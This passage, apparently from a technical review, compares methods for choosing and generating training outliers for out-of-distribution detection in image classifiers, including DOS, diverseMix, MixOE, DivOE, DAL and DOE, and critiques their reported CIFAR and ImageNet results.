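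Jiang and colleagues first measured how unevenly greedy selection draws from the pool. They passed TI-300K through a network pretrained on downsampled ImageNet images and sorted the resulting features into six clusters with K-means, which repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves each centre to the average of its images. ATOM-style greedy selection took nearly twice as many outliers from one cluster as from another.

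That imbalance is fairly mild. If the six shares fell in equal steps from the largest to the smallest, their entropy would be 1.77, compared with 1.79 for an even split and 0 for a single cluster. K-means clusters also differ in size, so a random sample would be somewhat uneven too.

The training test compared an even draw of outliers from all six clusters with a draw from just one, the most extreme imbalance possible. The even draw gave a much lower FPR95, while the single-cluster draw led to more unfamiliar test images getting scores close to those of familiar ones. This is good evidence that variety matters, but it is weaker evidence against greedy selection, which is much more like the even draw than the single-cluster one. Better evidence against greedy selection is that DOS missed fewer unfamiliar images than NTOM, which uses the same reject-class loss.

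### How DOS makes a selection

ATOM and POEM choose their outliers once per epoch. DOS chooses new ones for every training batch:

1. At the start of the epoch, draw random candidates from the pool and split them into groups, one for each batch of labelled images.
2. Pass a group through the current classifier. For each image, record the probability of the reject class and the list of features just before the final layer.
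3. Divide each list of features by its length, so that every list has length 1.
4. Run K-means on the group, with as many clusters as there are labelled images in the batch (64 in the experiments).
5. From each cluster, take the image with the lowest reject-class probability.
6. Train on the labelled images and the selected outliers, then move on to the next batch and the next group.

If an epoch covers 50,000 labelled images and goes through TI-300K once, each group has 384 candidates for 64 places, or six per place. DOS is therefore about as selective as ATOM, which keeps one candidate in four, and POEM, which keeps one in eight. But DOS compares each candidate only with similar images. Suppose 40 of the 384 candidates show stripes and are harder than all the rest. Greedy selection would fill 40 of the 64 places with these images. If K-means sorts them into five clusters, DOS selects only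 five of them.

The same rule can limit the damage from contamination. If 2% of the pool's images show known classes, a group contains about eight of them, and greedy selection might take them all. DOS would take only two if they formed two clusters of their own. But if they were scattered over eight clusters, each would probably be the hardest in its cluster and DOS would take all eight, so it's still best to clean the pool first. DOS also selects any odd image that forms a cluster by itself, however easy it is, because the cluster contains no other image to choose.

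To check whether DOS selected more varied outliers than greedy selection, Jiang and colleagues used the Calinski–Harabasz index, which divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them. DOS scored much higher, and its outliers were about as hard as those from greedy selection.

### Why DOS normalises the features

K-means groups images by the distance between their feature vectors, which depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Suppose the first coordinate responds to fur and the second to wheels. An image with strong signs of fur, at (10, 0), and one with faint signs of fur, at (1, 0), have vectors that point in the same direction but are 9 apart. A third image with faint signs of wheels, at (0, 1), is about 1.4 from (1, 0). With two clusters, K-means therefore groups the two images with faint signs of fur or wheels and puts the one with strong signs of fur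 in its own cluster.

Dividing each vector by its length turns the three into (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and K-means now puts the two furry images together. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so it depends only on their directions.

Jiang and colleagues point out that long feature vectors tend to go with confident predictions, and that unfamiliar images usually have shorter vectors. Without normalisation, K-means would partly group the candidates by how familiar they look. The clusters are meant to separate different kinds of content, and DOS already measures familiarity in step 5.

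In an experiment on CIFAR-100 with TI-300K, normalised features worked better than raw features or softmax probabilities. Raw features also worked better after principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions with the most variation, or whitening, which gives all directions equal variation. Neither method matched normalisation, perhaps because neither makes all the vectors the same length.

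### The clustering algorithm and the number of clusters

The choice of clustering algorithm mattered a great deal. The table shows results for DOS with ten known ImageNet classes and the other 990 as the pool. The miss rate is FPR95 with ID as the positive class.

| Grouping method | Missed (%) | AUROC (%) | Time per batch (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 20.71 | 96.76 | 4.5 |
| Spherical K-means | 24.11 | 96.48 | 3.1 |
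| Agglomerative clustering | 38.39 | 95.18 | 0.05 |
| K-means++ seeding | 48.19 | 95.13 | 2.0 |

Spherical K-means also rescales the centres to length 1. Agglomerative clustering starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters. K-means++ seeding chooses starting centres that are spread out. Jiang and colleagues timed two versions of a probabilistic method, which took about four minutes per batch and were too slow to use.

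A detector trained on random outliers with the same loss missed 28.48% in this task, so the last two methods in the table did worse than no selection at all. Selecting from every group is evidently not enough if the groups are poor. The AUROC figures are much closer together, so the methods differ mainly near the 95% threshold. Anyone who replaces K-means with a faster method should check FPR95 as well as AUROC.

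Jiang and colleagues also found that detection got worse with fewer clusters. This is to be expected, because with a single cluster the method would become ordinary greedy selection. They match the number of clusters to the batch size rather than tuning it.

*Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues, 2024) reports results for GReg+, a close relative of DOS. Like DOS, GReg+ runs K-means on normalised features, but it takes two outliers from each cluster. The detector is trained to reject the one with the lowest energy, which looks most familiar. The one with the highest energy is already easy to reject, and an added loss term makes the energy change less steeply around it, so that similar images get similar scores. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images missed, with TI-300K as the pool.

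| Number of clusters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 7.93 | 56.29 |
| 16 | 9.88 | 58.97 |
| 32 | 12.10 | 46.41 |
| 64 | 11.27 | 30.55 |

On CIFAR-100, going from 16 clusters to 64 roughly halved the miss rate. But if GReg+ took two outliers from each cluster throughout, the run with 16 clusters also trained on only a quarter as many outliers per batch. The models in the first row started from a trained classifier and had 20 epochs of fine-tuning, whereas GReg+ trained from scratch for 60 epochs, so clustering may not account for the whole improvement over them.

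Clustering didn't help GReg+ on CIFAR-10. Sharifi and colleagues suggest that this task is simple enough for the network to learn from all the outliers without selection. That can't be the whole explanation, because DOS missed only 2.41% in their own tests on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network.

### Time and accuracy

On CIFAR-100 with TI-300K, clustering takes 0.0461 of the 0.384 seconds that DOS needs for each batch, or 12%. Over 100 epochs, that is about one hour out of eight. The clustering time excludes computing features for all the candidates, which DOS also requires and random selection avoids.

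Clustering can take far longer with a larger pool. In the ImageNet task, K-means took 4.5 seconds per batch. With about 13,000 labelled images in batches of 64, this adds up to roughly 25 hours over 100 epochs. K-means is probably this slow because the images of 990 classes are split into only about 200 groups, one per batch, so each group has more than 6,000 candidates. Drawing fewer candidates each epoch would save time, and DOS did almost as well with a quarter of this pool. The time K-means needs for each pass is proportional to the number of images, so a quarter of the candidates should take about a quarter of the time.

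Jiang and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for the extra work. In their CIFAR-100 tests during training, DOS nearly reached its best AUROC early on, while random selection and NTOM were still improving at epoch 100. This is promising, but a model taken partway through a 100-epoch run differs from one from a completed shorter run, because the learning rate drops at epochs 75 and 90. Testing whether DOS saves time would require shortening the whole schedule, including those drops, and comparing the final models.

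The effect of DOS on accuracy is less certain. In the original experiment with TI-300K, a model trained with DOS classified 75.5% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 75.6% for ordinary training. When Sharifi and colleagues ran the published code, apparently with a ResNet instead of the original DenseNet, they got only 47.7% on CIFAR-100 and 78.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.4% and 91.1% for their own method. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also lower with a DenseNet, at 87.06% for DOS and 94.03% for ordinary training.

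The settings may not have suited DOS, since its miss rate on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet was also worse than in the original paper (34.92% against 24.4%). Even so, an accuracy loss this large would make a classifier useless for many purposes, so anyone who adopts DOS should watch accuracy from the first few epochs.

### Coverage, core-sets and optimal transport

Other fields have long studied how to choose a small set that represents a large one. A core-set is a subset of the training data on which a model learns nearly as well as on all of it. Some core-set methods drop images that lie close to others in feature space, which is similar to what DOS does. But Jiang and colleagues point out that those methods choose familiar images to improve classification.

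Core-set methods would need changes before they could select outliers. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) notes that most of these methods assume clean data and recommends filtering out outliers before selection, though it acknowledges that outliers can carry useful information about the decision boundary. In an outlier pool, the "clean" images are the ones from outside the known classes, so a builder would have to filter out images of the known classes instead.

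The two approaches can also rank selections differently. Jiang and colleagues define the diversity of a selection as the average distance from each selected image to its nearest selected neighbour. Suppose the pool is spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10. A selection at 0, 1, 9 and 10 has a diversity of 1, while one at 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 has a diversity of 1.5, even though it leaves more than half of the line empty. A core-set method that measures coverage would use the largest distance from any pool image to the nearest selected one. This distance is 4 for the first selection and 5.5 for the second, so the first is better by this measure. Coverage seems closer to what outlier exposure needs, though a single image far from the rest can determine the result.

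Optimal transport finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. It could in principle match a small selection to a whole pool, but recent work in this field uses it for other purposes. Peng and colleagues describe ETOOD, which uses it to find familiar images in a mixed pool. An earlier method, UDG, uses K-means for the same task. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) uses optimal transport to create outliers. It picks points in a feature space outside the region of the familiar images, and an image generator turns them into pictures.

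This fits a wider shift away from selection. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues divided existing outlier exposure research into work that generates diverse outliers and work that changes the training loss. DOS therefore remains a reasonable starting point for a builder who wants to select varied outliers from an existing pool.

### Why classifiers confuse rare classes with outliers

DOS groups outliers by appearance. When some known classes have far fewer training images than others, the known class an outlier resembles also matters. The usual test is a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 in which class sizes shrink in alphabetical order, from 5,000 airplane images to 50 truck images.

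Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, measured how much harder detection is with long-tailed data. With standard OE, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as outliers rose from 14.59% on the balanced data to 34.80% on the long-tailed data. In a plot of the network's features, the common classes were well separated from the outliers, but rare classes such as horses and ships overlapped heavily with them. They suggest that the classifier was trained on too few examples of the rare classes to be confident about them, and that it also learns to give outliers low confidence.

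Contamination lowers confidence much more for rare classes than for common ones. Suppose each epoch uses equal numbers of labelled images and outliers, weighted equally, and 50 of the outliers are vans that look just like the trucks. The ideal classifier's confidence in a truck is then only 0.55. If 50 outliers look just like the airplanes instead, its confidence in an airplane is still 0.99, because there are 100 times as many labelled airplanes as trucks.

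Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* that classifiers often assign outliers to common classes with high confidence, because those classes dominate training. A detector for unbalanced data therefore has to avoid both rejecting images from rare classes, such as trucks, and accepting outliers as members of common classes, such as airplanes.

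Rebalancing the classifier doesn't solve this by itself. Wang and colleagues combined OE with three standard methods for unbalanced data, and AUROC on long-tailed CIFAR-10 fell slightly each time, from 89.92% to between 89.34% and 89.58%.

The uniform target may be part of the problem. The long-tailed CIFAR-10 has about 12,400 labelled images. If training uses the same number of outliers, with a weight of 0.5 and a target of 0.1 for every class, the outliers contribute as much towards the truck output as 620 trucks would, compared with 50 real ones. A reject class avoids this by giving outliers their own output. In tests by Miao and colleagues, using it alone barely changed AUROC (89.91%, against 89.76% for OE), although the error rate at the 95% threshold fell from 53.19% to 41.13%. The AUROC advantage was clearer when they also corrected the logits for class size (91.56% against 89.46%).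 *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses the uniform target.

Wei, Wang and Zhang argue in *EAT* that a single reject class is a poor fit for outliers of many kinds, so they replace it with several, for example 30 for the long-tailed CIFAR-100. They label each outlier with the reject class to which the current model gives the highest probability, and use the total probability of all the reject classes as the OOD score. This labeling is a form of clustering inside the classifier, although the outliers themselves are a random sample.

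*EAT* wrongly flagged 28.83% of familiar images on the long-tailed CIFAR-10, compared with 34.65% for OE. Besides adding reject classes, it averages three classifiers, pastes images of rare classes onto outlier backgrounds and then fine-tunes on the labelled data. When Feng and colleagues ran it without the fine-tuning, it wrongly flagged 33.01%, so the reject classes may account for only a small part of the gain.

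Results conflict on whether hard outlier mining helps when the data is unbalanced. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that NTOM, which mines hard outliers, wrongly flagged 29.03% of familiar images, compared with 34.98% for SOFL, which trains on random outliers. Feng and colleagues found that NTOM did worse, at 36.53% compared with 33.67% for SOFL.

### Balancing outliers between common and rare classes

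Feng and colleagues, whose method sorts outliers by how much they resemble rare classes, treat the smallest 60% of classes as rare. In CIFAR-10, these are deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, so an outlier's score, which leaves out the reject class, is:

score = 1 − (p_airplane + p_automobile + p_bird + p_cat)

(The formula in the paper contains a logarithm, which doesn't match its description of the score as a sum of probabilities.)

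A helicopter that the classifier classifies as an airplane might score 0.1, and a zebra classified as a horse might score 0.9. For each batch of 256 labelled images, the method sorts 768 random candidates into equal thirds: "tail-like" (similar to rare classes), neutral, and "head-like" (similar to common ones). The model trains on about 85 outliers from each third for the first 150 of 200 epochs, then on all 256 neutral ones.

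The boundaries between the groups depend on the other candidates. If the classifier assigns most outliers to common classes, the middle third might have scores between 0.1 and 0.2, and those outliers would hardly be neutral. A builder should record the scores at the two boundaries during training. If both are low, fixed limits such as 0.33 and 0.67 may work better, although some batches might then have too few tail-like outliers to fill that group's share.

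The table compares the full method with OE and with TSCL, an earlier reject-class method that uses random outliers. "Flagged" is FPR95 in percent, with OOD as the positive class.

| Long-tailed dataset | Flagged, OE | Flagged, TSCL | Flagged, Feng and colleagues | Accuracy, OE | Accuracy, Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.81 | 30.19 | 27.73 | 73.48 | 79.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.54 | 65.36 | 62.86 | 39.99 | 42.81 |
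| ImageNet | 87.31 | 78.65 | 73.04 | 43.20 | 46.19 |

The method did best on all three datasets, and it helped the rare classes most. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy over OE from 60.93% to 70.44% for rare classes and from 86.03% to 87.53% for common ones. But detection is still poor. On ImageNet, the detector has to wrongly flag almost three quarters of familiar images to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

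Selection accounts for only part of these gains, because the method also adds two losses that push outliers away from the common and rare classes. On CIFAR-100, a plain reject class wrongly flagged 64.90% of familiar images, and adding the two losses with random outliers made detection slightly worse. Selecting the outliers then improved the result by 2.5 points, which left it only 1.6 points better than the plain reject class. It's unclear how much selection would achieve without the added losses.

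Feng and colleagues got good results by training first on the mixture and then on neutral outliers. Extra epochs on the mixture helped more than extra epochs on neutral outliers. As with DOS, variety seems to matter more than concentrating on one kind of ambiguous image.

The advantage of the full method shrinks when the classes are less unequal. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC lead over the next best method was 1.4 points when the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, 0.4 points at a ratio of 50, and 0.2 points at a ratio of 20. Its lead in FPR95 shrank less, from 2.5 points to 1.8. The extra sorting may not be worthwhile for mildly unbalanced data.

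When the imbalance is severe, a builder could combine the two kinds of grouping by running K-means separately on the head-like, neutral and tail-like candidates. If 768 candidates were split evenly among these three groups, with about 85 clusters in each, every selected outlier would be the hardest of about three similar images. Neither paper tests this combination, so a builder would need to compare it with random selection before relying on it.

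## Widening a narrow pool by mixing and transforming outliers

If a pool has many photographs of only a few subjects, selecting images by ranking or clustering cannot supply the missing subjects. Several methods therefore make new outliers from the existing ones. They blend outliers with each other or with familiar images, or alter outliers until the classifier becomes more confident about them.

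*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, by Yao, Han and colleagues, makes the most explicit argument for variety and introduces *diverseMix*, which blends outliers with each other. Miss rates below are FPR95 with ID as the positive class.

### The argument for variety

Yao and colleagues group outliers by what they show. They define one set as more diverse than another if it covers all of the other's groups and at least one more, regardless of how many images each set contains. A pool of bridges, soup and tractors is more diverse than a pool of bridges and soup. The definition can't rank a pool of bridges and soup against one of tractors and bottles, because neither covers all of the other's groups.

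They then prove an upper bound on a detector's error. For a detector h trained on M images, counting both familiar images and outliers, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error of h ≤ training error + reducible error + distribution-shift error + complexity + √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)) + β

- **Training error** is the average error of h on its training images.
- **Reducible error** measures how far h is from an ideal detector for the training data. It counts most the inputs whose frequency differs between training and test, and it vanishes if training finds the ideal detector.
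- **Distribution-shift error** concerns all the detectors that do as well as possible on the training distribution. It is the largest disagreement, on test inputs, between any of them and a detector that is ideal for the test.
- **Complexity** measures how easily this family of detectors can fit random labels.
- **β** is four times the lowest test error that any detector could achieve.

The variety of the outliers affects the bound through the distribution-shift error. Adding a new kind of outlier rules out every detector that gets it wrong, so fewer detectors remain ideal for the training data. The largest disagreement between the remaining detectors can't exceed the largest in the original set, so if the other terms stay the same, the bound for the more varied pool is no higher.

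Suppose a detector uses one feature and rejects everything that scores above a cutoff. Familiar images score between −1 and 1, the pool's outliers all score above 10, and the test outliers score 3 or 6 in equal numbers. Any cutoff between 1 and 10 separates the training data perfectly, but a cutoff of 6 or higher misses every test outlier. Adding outliers that score 4 to the pool leaves only the cutoffs between 1 and 4. A cutoff between 3 and 4 still misses the test outliers at 3 but catches those at 6, so the largest possible miss rate falls from 100% to 50%.

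To apply this to blending, Yao and colleagues assume that a blend of two kinds of outlier belongs to neither kind, as long as neither image has too small a share. Blends then count as new groups. The blended set also includes the original images, as blends with a weight of 0 or 1, so it is more diverse by definition and its bound is no higher.

### What the bound leaves open

Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. In the cutoff example, training on the narrow pool might settle on a cutoff of 2, which misses no test outliers, while training on the wider pool might settle on 3.5, which misses half of them, even though the wider pool has the lower bound. The theorem also allows the two bounds to be equal, so a more varied pool may not lower the bound at all.

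The comparison also assumes that training fits the wider set as well as the narrow one. Yao and colleagues justify this with a theorem that sufficiently deep ReLU networks can approximate any integrable function, but a real network has a fixed size. If it can't reject all the new outliers and still accept the familiar images, its training error rises. The best compromise for the wider pool may then not be ideal for the narrow one, in which case it no longer follows that adding outliers leaves fewer ideal detectors. *BootOOD* raises the related practical concern that making one classifier accommodate many kinds of outlier can lower its accuracy on familiar classes.

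The most doubtful assumption is that a blend is a new kind of content. An equal blend of a bridge photo and a soup photo looks like a double exposure, which a camera will rarely produce. It counts as new under the definition because it belongs to neither original group, but by that standard an image of pure static would also add variety.

In pixel space, every blend lies between its two sources, so blending fills gaps in the pool without extending its outer limits. It also pulls images towards the average. If the two weights are λ and 1 − λ, the variance of the blends is that of the originals multiplied by λ² + (1 − λ)², a factor that averages 0.6 when diverseMix blends two equally familiar outliers. A network's features aren't linear, so blends may still reach new parts of feature space, but that needs measuring. *RODEO* (2025), which turns familiar images into outliers, measures this with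 scores for the diversity of its outliers and their closeness to the familiar images.

The pool swaps described earlier also fit the theory poorly. Tiny Images is the more diverse pool by this definition, since its nouns should cover nearly all of ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes, yet detectors for CIFAR-100 did much better with ImageNet-RC.

### How diverseMix chooses the mixing weights

For each batch, diverseMix scores the outliers with the current model, pairs them at random and blends each pair pixel by pixel:

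x̂ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j, with λ drawn from Beta(αŝ_i, αŝ_j)

The Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1, and its two parameters control where they fall. They depend on S, a score that is higher for images the model finds more familiar:

ŝ_i = exp(S_i/T) / (exp(S_i/T) + exp(S_j/T))

The values ŝ_i and ŝ_j add up to 1, so the average λ is ŝ_i. The outlier that the model has not yet learned to reject therefore gets the larger share on average. The temperature T controls how strongly the weights respond to a difference in scores, and α controls how much they vary around their average.

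If a photograph of a bridge has a score of 9 and one of soup has a score of 5, the published CIFAR settings, α = 4 and T = 10, give ŝ of about 0.60 for the bridge and 0.40 for the soup. The weight λ is drawn from Beta(2.4, 1.6), which has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If the draw is 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in the bridge photograph and 40 in the soup photograph becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 40 = 152.

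With T = 1, the same scores would give the bridge an average share of 98%, and more than 99% in about four draws out of five. The method would then mostly use the harder image of each pair without blending it.

The algorithm trains only on blended outliers, not the originals. When two outliers have equal scores, only about 1.5% of draws give one image more than 95% of the weight, so nearly unblended outliers are rare in training. Since the familiar images are never blended, the model could learn to identify outliers by signs of blending. The detectors performed well on ordinary test photographs, so they must have learned more than this cue.

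### Random mixing against adaptive mixing

Yao and colleagues tested several treatments of the same outliers, drawn from ImageNet-RC, using the energy margin loss. The table shows average miss rates in percent over the usual six test collections. Where two figures appear, the paper's main text and appendix report different values.

| Treatment of the outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
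| None | 5.43 | 16.30 |
| Gaussian noise on half of them | 6.69 | 19.94 |
| Colour changes | 8.83 or 4.34 | 24.36 or 14.47 |
| CutMix (pasting a patch of one into another) | 5.76 or 6.38 | 15.95 or 17.07 |
| Random mixing | 4.00 | 12.56 |
| diverseMix, T = 1 | 5.43 | 15.62 |
| diverseMix, T = 5 | 3.87 | 10.27 |
| diverseMix, T = 10 | 1.92 | 8.51 |
| diverseMix, T = 20 | 2.75 | 9.49 |

Random mixing removed about a quarter of the misses on both datasets. Adaptive mixing with T = 10 removed about half of the remaining misses on CIFAR-10 and a third on CIFAR-100. These differences are several times the standard deviations between runs.

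However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptation. Random mixing used Beta(4, 4), while diverseMix uses Beta(2, 2) for two outliers with equal scores, so its weights vary more even when there is no score difference to adapt to. Raising T weakens the adaptation and brings the method closer to random mixing with Beta(2, 2). At T = 20, diverseMix responds to score differences about half as strongly as at T = 10, yet it still clearly beat random mixing with Beta(4, 4). Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wider spread of weights. Running random mixing with Beta(2, 2) would test this.

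The results at T = 1 suggest that blending matters. If scores typically differ by a few points, this setting mostly picks the harder outlier of each pair rather than blending the two, and it did little better than no treatment. T needs to be chosen carefully, since on CIFAR-10 the advantage over random mixing almost disappeared at T = 5.

CutMix fits the theory poorly, because it also combines two kinds of content in one image but brought no clear benefit. The main text and the appendix give different figures for colour changes, and the main text relies on the worse pair to argue that an outlier has to change its content to help. If the appendix is right, colour changes that leave the content alone achieved about three quarters of random mixing's improvement on CIFAR-10 and half of it on CIFAR-100.

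### Results on the benchmarks

On CIFAR-100, diverseMix missed 8.51% of unfamiliar images and POEM missed 15.14%. On CIFAR-10, they missed 1.92% and 2.54%, respectively. diverseMix classified 74.60% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, about the same as the version without mixing (74.49%). Training diverseMix took 2.20 hours, compared with 1.99 hours for random outliers with the energy loss and 8.47 hours for POEM.

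The lead over POEM on CIFAR-100 is about 11 standard errors, but results vary as much with a paper's set-up as with the method. Jiang and colleagues got 9.4% on CIFAR-100 from random, unblended outliers with the same pool and type of loss, and 3.2% from DOS. Yao and colleagues cite DOS but don't compare against it.

On ImageNet-200, with the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes as outliers, diverseMix reduced OE's miss rate on far OOD inputs from 54.95% to 48.58% but raised it slightly on near OOD inputs, from 59.12% to 59.81%. This makes sense if blending fills gaps between the existing outliers without moving them closer to the familiar classes.

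Blending also worked on text when Yao and colleagues mixed the numerical representations of the words. With movie reviews as the familiar data and Wikipedia text as the outliers, it lowered the average miss rate from 20.60% for OE to 14.27%.

### MixOE: blending outliers with familiar images

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, deal with fine-grained classes, such as species of bird. They found that even a varied outlier pool leaves gaps close to such classes, where an unknown species would fall. MixOE tries to fill them by blending each outlier with a familiar image. The target is a blend too:

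target = λ × (correct class) + (1 − λ) × (equal probabilities)

For ten classes and λ = 0.7, the target is 0.73 for the correct class and 0.03 for each of the others. The classifier's confidence should thus fall gradually rather than abruptly as a familiar image turns into an outlier.

MixOE has mostly done worse than standard OE on ordinary benchmarks. When three groups re-ran it on CIFAR-100, it missed 6 to 8 percentage points more images than OE each time. On ImageNet-200, it missed more near inputs than OE (68.43% against 59.12%) but fewer far ones (50.51% against 54.95%), the opposite of what its design would suggest.

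In *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a later test on fine-grained classes, Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025) trained classifiers of birds, aircraft and butterflies and held out some classes as OOD data. They removed these three subjects from WebVision, a collection of about 2.4 million web images, and drew outliers from the rest. With mixing weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, MixOE reached an AUROC above 99% on all three datasets. They didn't run standard OE, so the test doesn't show how much of this result came from blending.

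It does show that half-and-half blends can be a poor choice. On birds, FPR95 was 1.63% when most mixing weights were close to 0 or 1 (a Beta parameter of 0.3) and 8.12% when most were near 0.5 (a Beta parameter of 10).

Shinohara and colleagues also tried adding a loss that makes the logits of a blended image match the blend of the two images' logits. With evenly drawn weights, it reduced FPR95 on birds from 3.50% to 0.37% but also lowered accuracy from 84.88% to 79.63%. It improved both measures on aircraft. Someone who needs an accurate bird classifier would probably do better without this loss.

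### DivOE: pushing outliers towards the boundary

DivOE alters individual outliers instead of combining them. Zhu, Yu and colleagues describe it in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Set aside a fraction of the outliers, such as half.
2. For each of these, compute how a small change in every pixel would affect the outlier loss.
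3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, which makes the classifier more confident about the image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, keeping each pixel within a distance ε of its original value.
5. Train on the labelled images, the unaltered outliers and the altered ones.

ATOM does almost the same to half of its selected outliers to defend against attackers. DivOE allows changes large enough to see, because it is meant to create new outliers rather than withstand hidden tampering.

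With Tiny ImageNet as the pool, DivOE lowered OE's miss rate from 27.67% to 24.80% on CIFAR-100, and accuracy hardly changed (75.41% to 75.24%). When Zhu and colleagues added DivOE to greedy selection and POEM, it improved them by 1.5 to 2.6 points on the two CIFAR datasets. Altering every outlier in the batch could make detection worse than altering only some. Very large alterations brought the results back towards those of standard OE.

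Changing pixels this way keeps the subject of the photograph. A bridge with a pattern of noise on it is still a bridge, so DivOE adds more difficulty than new content. It also took 4.88 hours in tests by Yao and colleagues, more than twice as long as diverseMix.

### DAL: the worst outliers within a fixed distance

*Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the distance between the training outliers and the unfamiliar inputs the model meets later. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that images would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its method, DAL, trains the model on the distribution it handles worst among those within Wasserstein distance ρ of the outlier pool.

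Apart from sampling error, the resulting bound on the detector's risk has two parts. One is the lowest risk the model can achieve against the worst distribution in the ball. The other is proportional to

max(W − ρ, 0)

where W is the distance from the pool to the real unfamiliar inputs. If W is 12 and ρ is 10, only a distance of 2 remains uncovered, and a radius of 12 or more covers it entirely. But a larger ball also contains worse distributions, so the achievable risk rises. Once the ball reaches the familiar images themselves, the model has to be unsure about the very inputs it should recognise.

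Searching over whole distributions is impractical, so DAL uses an equivalent problem that treats each outlier separately. It takes the features of an outlier just before the final layer and adds a change p that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(outlier loss at the changed features) − γ × (size of p)

DAL finds p in ten gradient steps and then trains on the changed features. The penalty weight γ rises when the average change exceeds the radius ρ and falls when it is smaller. DAL saves computation because it doesn't have to turn the changed features back into images. But the guarantee is looser in practice because the network's features keep changing during training, so a radius of 10 doesn't always represent the same degree of change.

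With Tiny Images as the pool, DAL reduced OE's miss rate from 43.14% to 29.68% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.67% to 2.68% on CIFAR-10. It also helped with near inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the test, the miss rate fell from 29.40% to 25.45%, though AUROC rose only from 94.20% to 94.34%.

DAL is the hardest of these methods to tune. Wang, Fang and colleagues list candidate values for five settings, which together make 7,200 combinations. A builder with few validation outliers could easily pick a combination that works well on those outliers but on few others.

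### DOE: changing the model instead of the images

In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) get new outliers without altering the images. Their method, DOE, changes a layer's weights, which can have the same effect as changing its input. Suppose a layer multiplies two features by weights 2 and 1 and adds the results. For an image with features (1, 3), the output is 5. If the first weight rises to 3, the output becomes 6, which is also what the original weights would give for an image with features (1.5, 3). The outlier loss under the changed weights is thus the loss the original weights would give for that second image.

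Each training step after a short warm-up has three parts:

1. Find a small change to the weights that leaves the model far from its best possible performance on the outliers. DOE estimates this from the size of a gradient and takes one step to find the change.
2. Compute the outlier loss with the changed weights and the classification loss with the original ones.
3. Update the original weights to reduce both losses.

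The proof that this amounts to transforming the input image holds for a whole network only if every layer's weight matrix is invertible. Layers that change the number of features don't meet this condition. Wang, Ye and colleagues also assume that the implied images are still outliers, an assumption nobody can check by looking at the images.

On CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as the pool, DOE reduced the miss rate from 45.68% to 25.38%. Changing the weights at random reduced it to 32.50%, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on searching for a bad case. Altering the pixels adversarially, much as DivOE does, reduced it only to 45.24%.

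The method can lower accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues re-ran it, accuracy was 71.41% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.41% for OE, and 92.82% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.51% for OE.

### How the methods did in each other's tests

The table gives miss rates on CIFAR-100 from the four papers that introduced DOE, DivOE, DAL and diverseMix. The test collections and training schedules differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

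| Source | Pool | OE | MixOE | DOE | DivOE | DAL | diverseMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 45.68 | 52.04 | 25.38 | – | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 27.67 | 35.26 | 30.69 | 24.80 | – | – |
| Wang, Fang and colleagues | Tiny Images | 43.14 | – | 40.95 | – | 29.68 | – |
| Yao and colleagues | ImageNet-RC | 19.54 | 27.71 | – | 18.91 | – | 8.51 |

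Every new method came first in its own paper, but the leads of DOE and DivOE shrank when other papers re-ran them. DOE led OE by 20 points in its own paper and by 2 points in DAL's. In DivOE's paper, DOE fell behind OE, although its AUROC was still higher. DivOE's lead shrank from 2.9 points to 0.6. Researchers usually tune their own method most carefully, which probably explains part of this. No other paper covered here re-ran DAL or diverseMix, so it seems wise to treat their leads with caution too.

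Few recent studies compare ways of mixing and transforming outliers. The 2025 test by Shinohara and colleagues covers only MixOE and its variants. Researchers in autonomous driving paste objects from other datasets into street scenes, but *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found little research on how the choice of outliers affects detection.

On the full ImageNet task, widening has achieved little so far in repeated tests. Zhu and colleagues got 60.12% with DivOE, against 61.94% for OE. RecOE, the loss from Shen and colleagues, reached 36.32% with outliers from the same source. DOE showed a larger gain over OE in its own tests (59.83%, against 73.80%), but the OE baseline there was much worse.

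### When a better pool would do more

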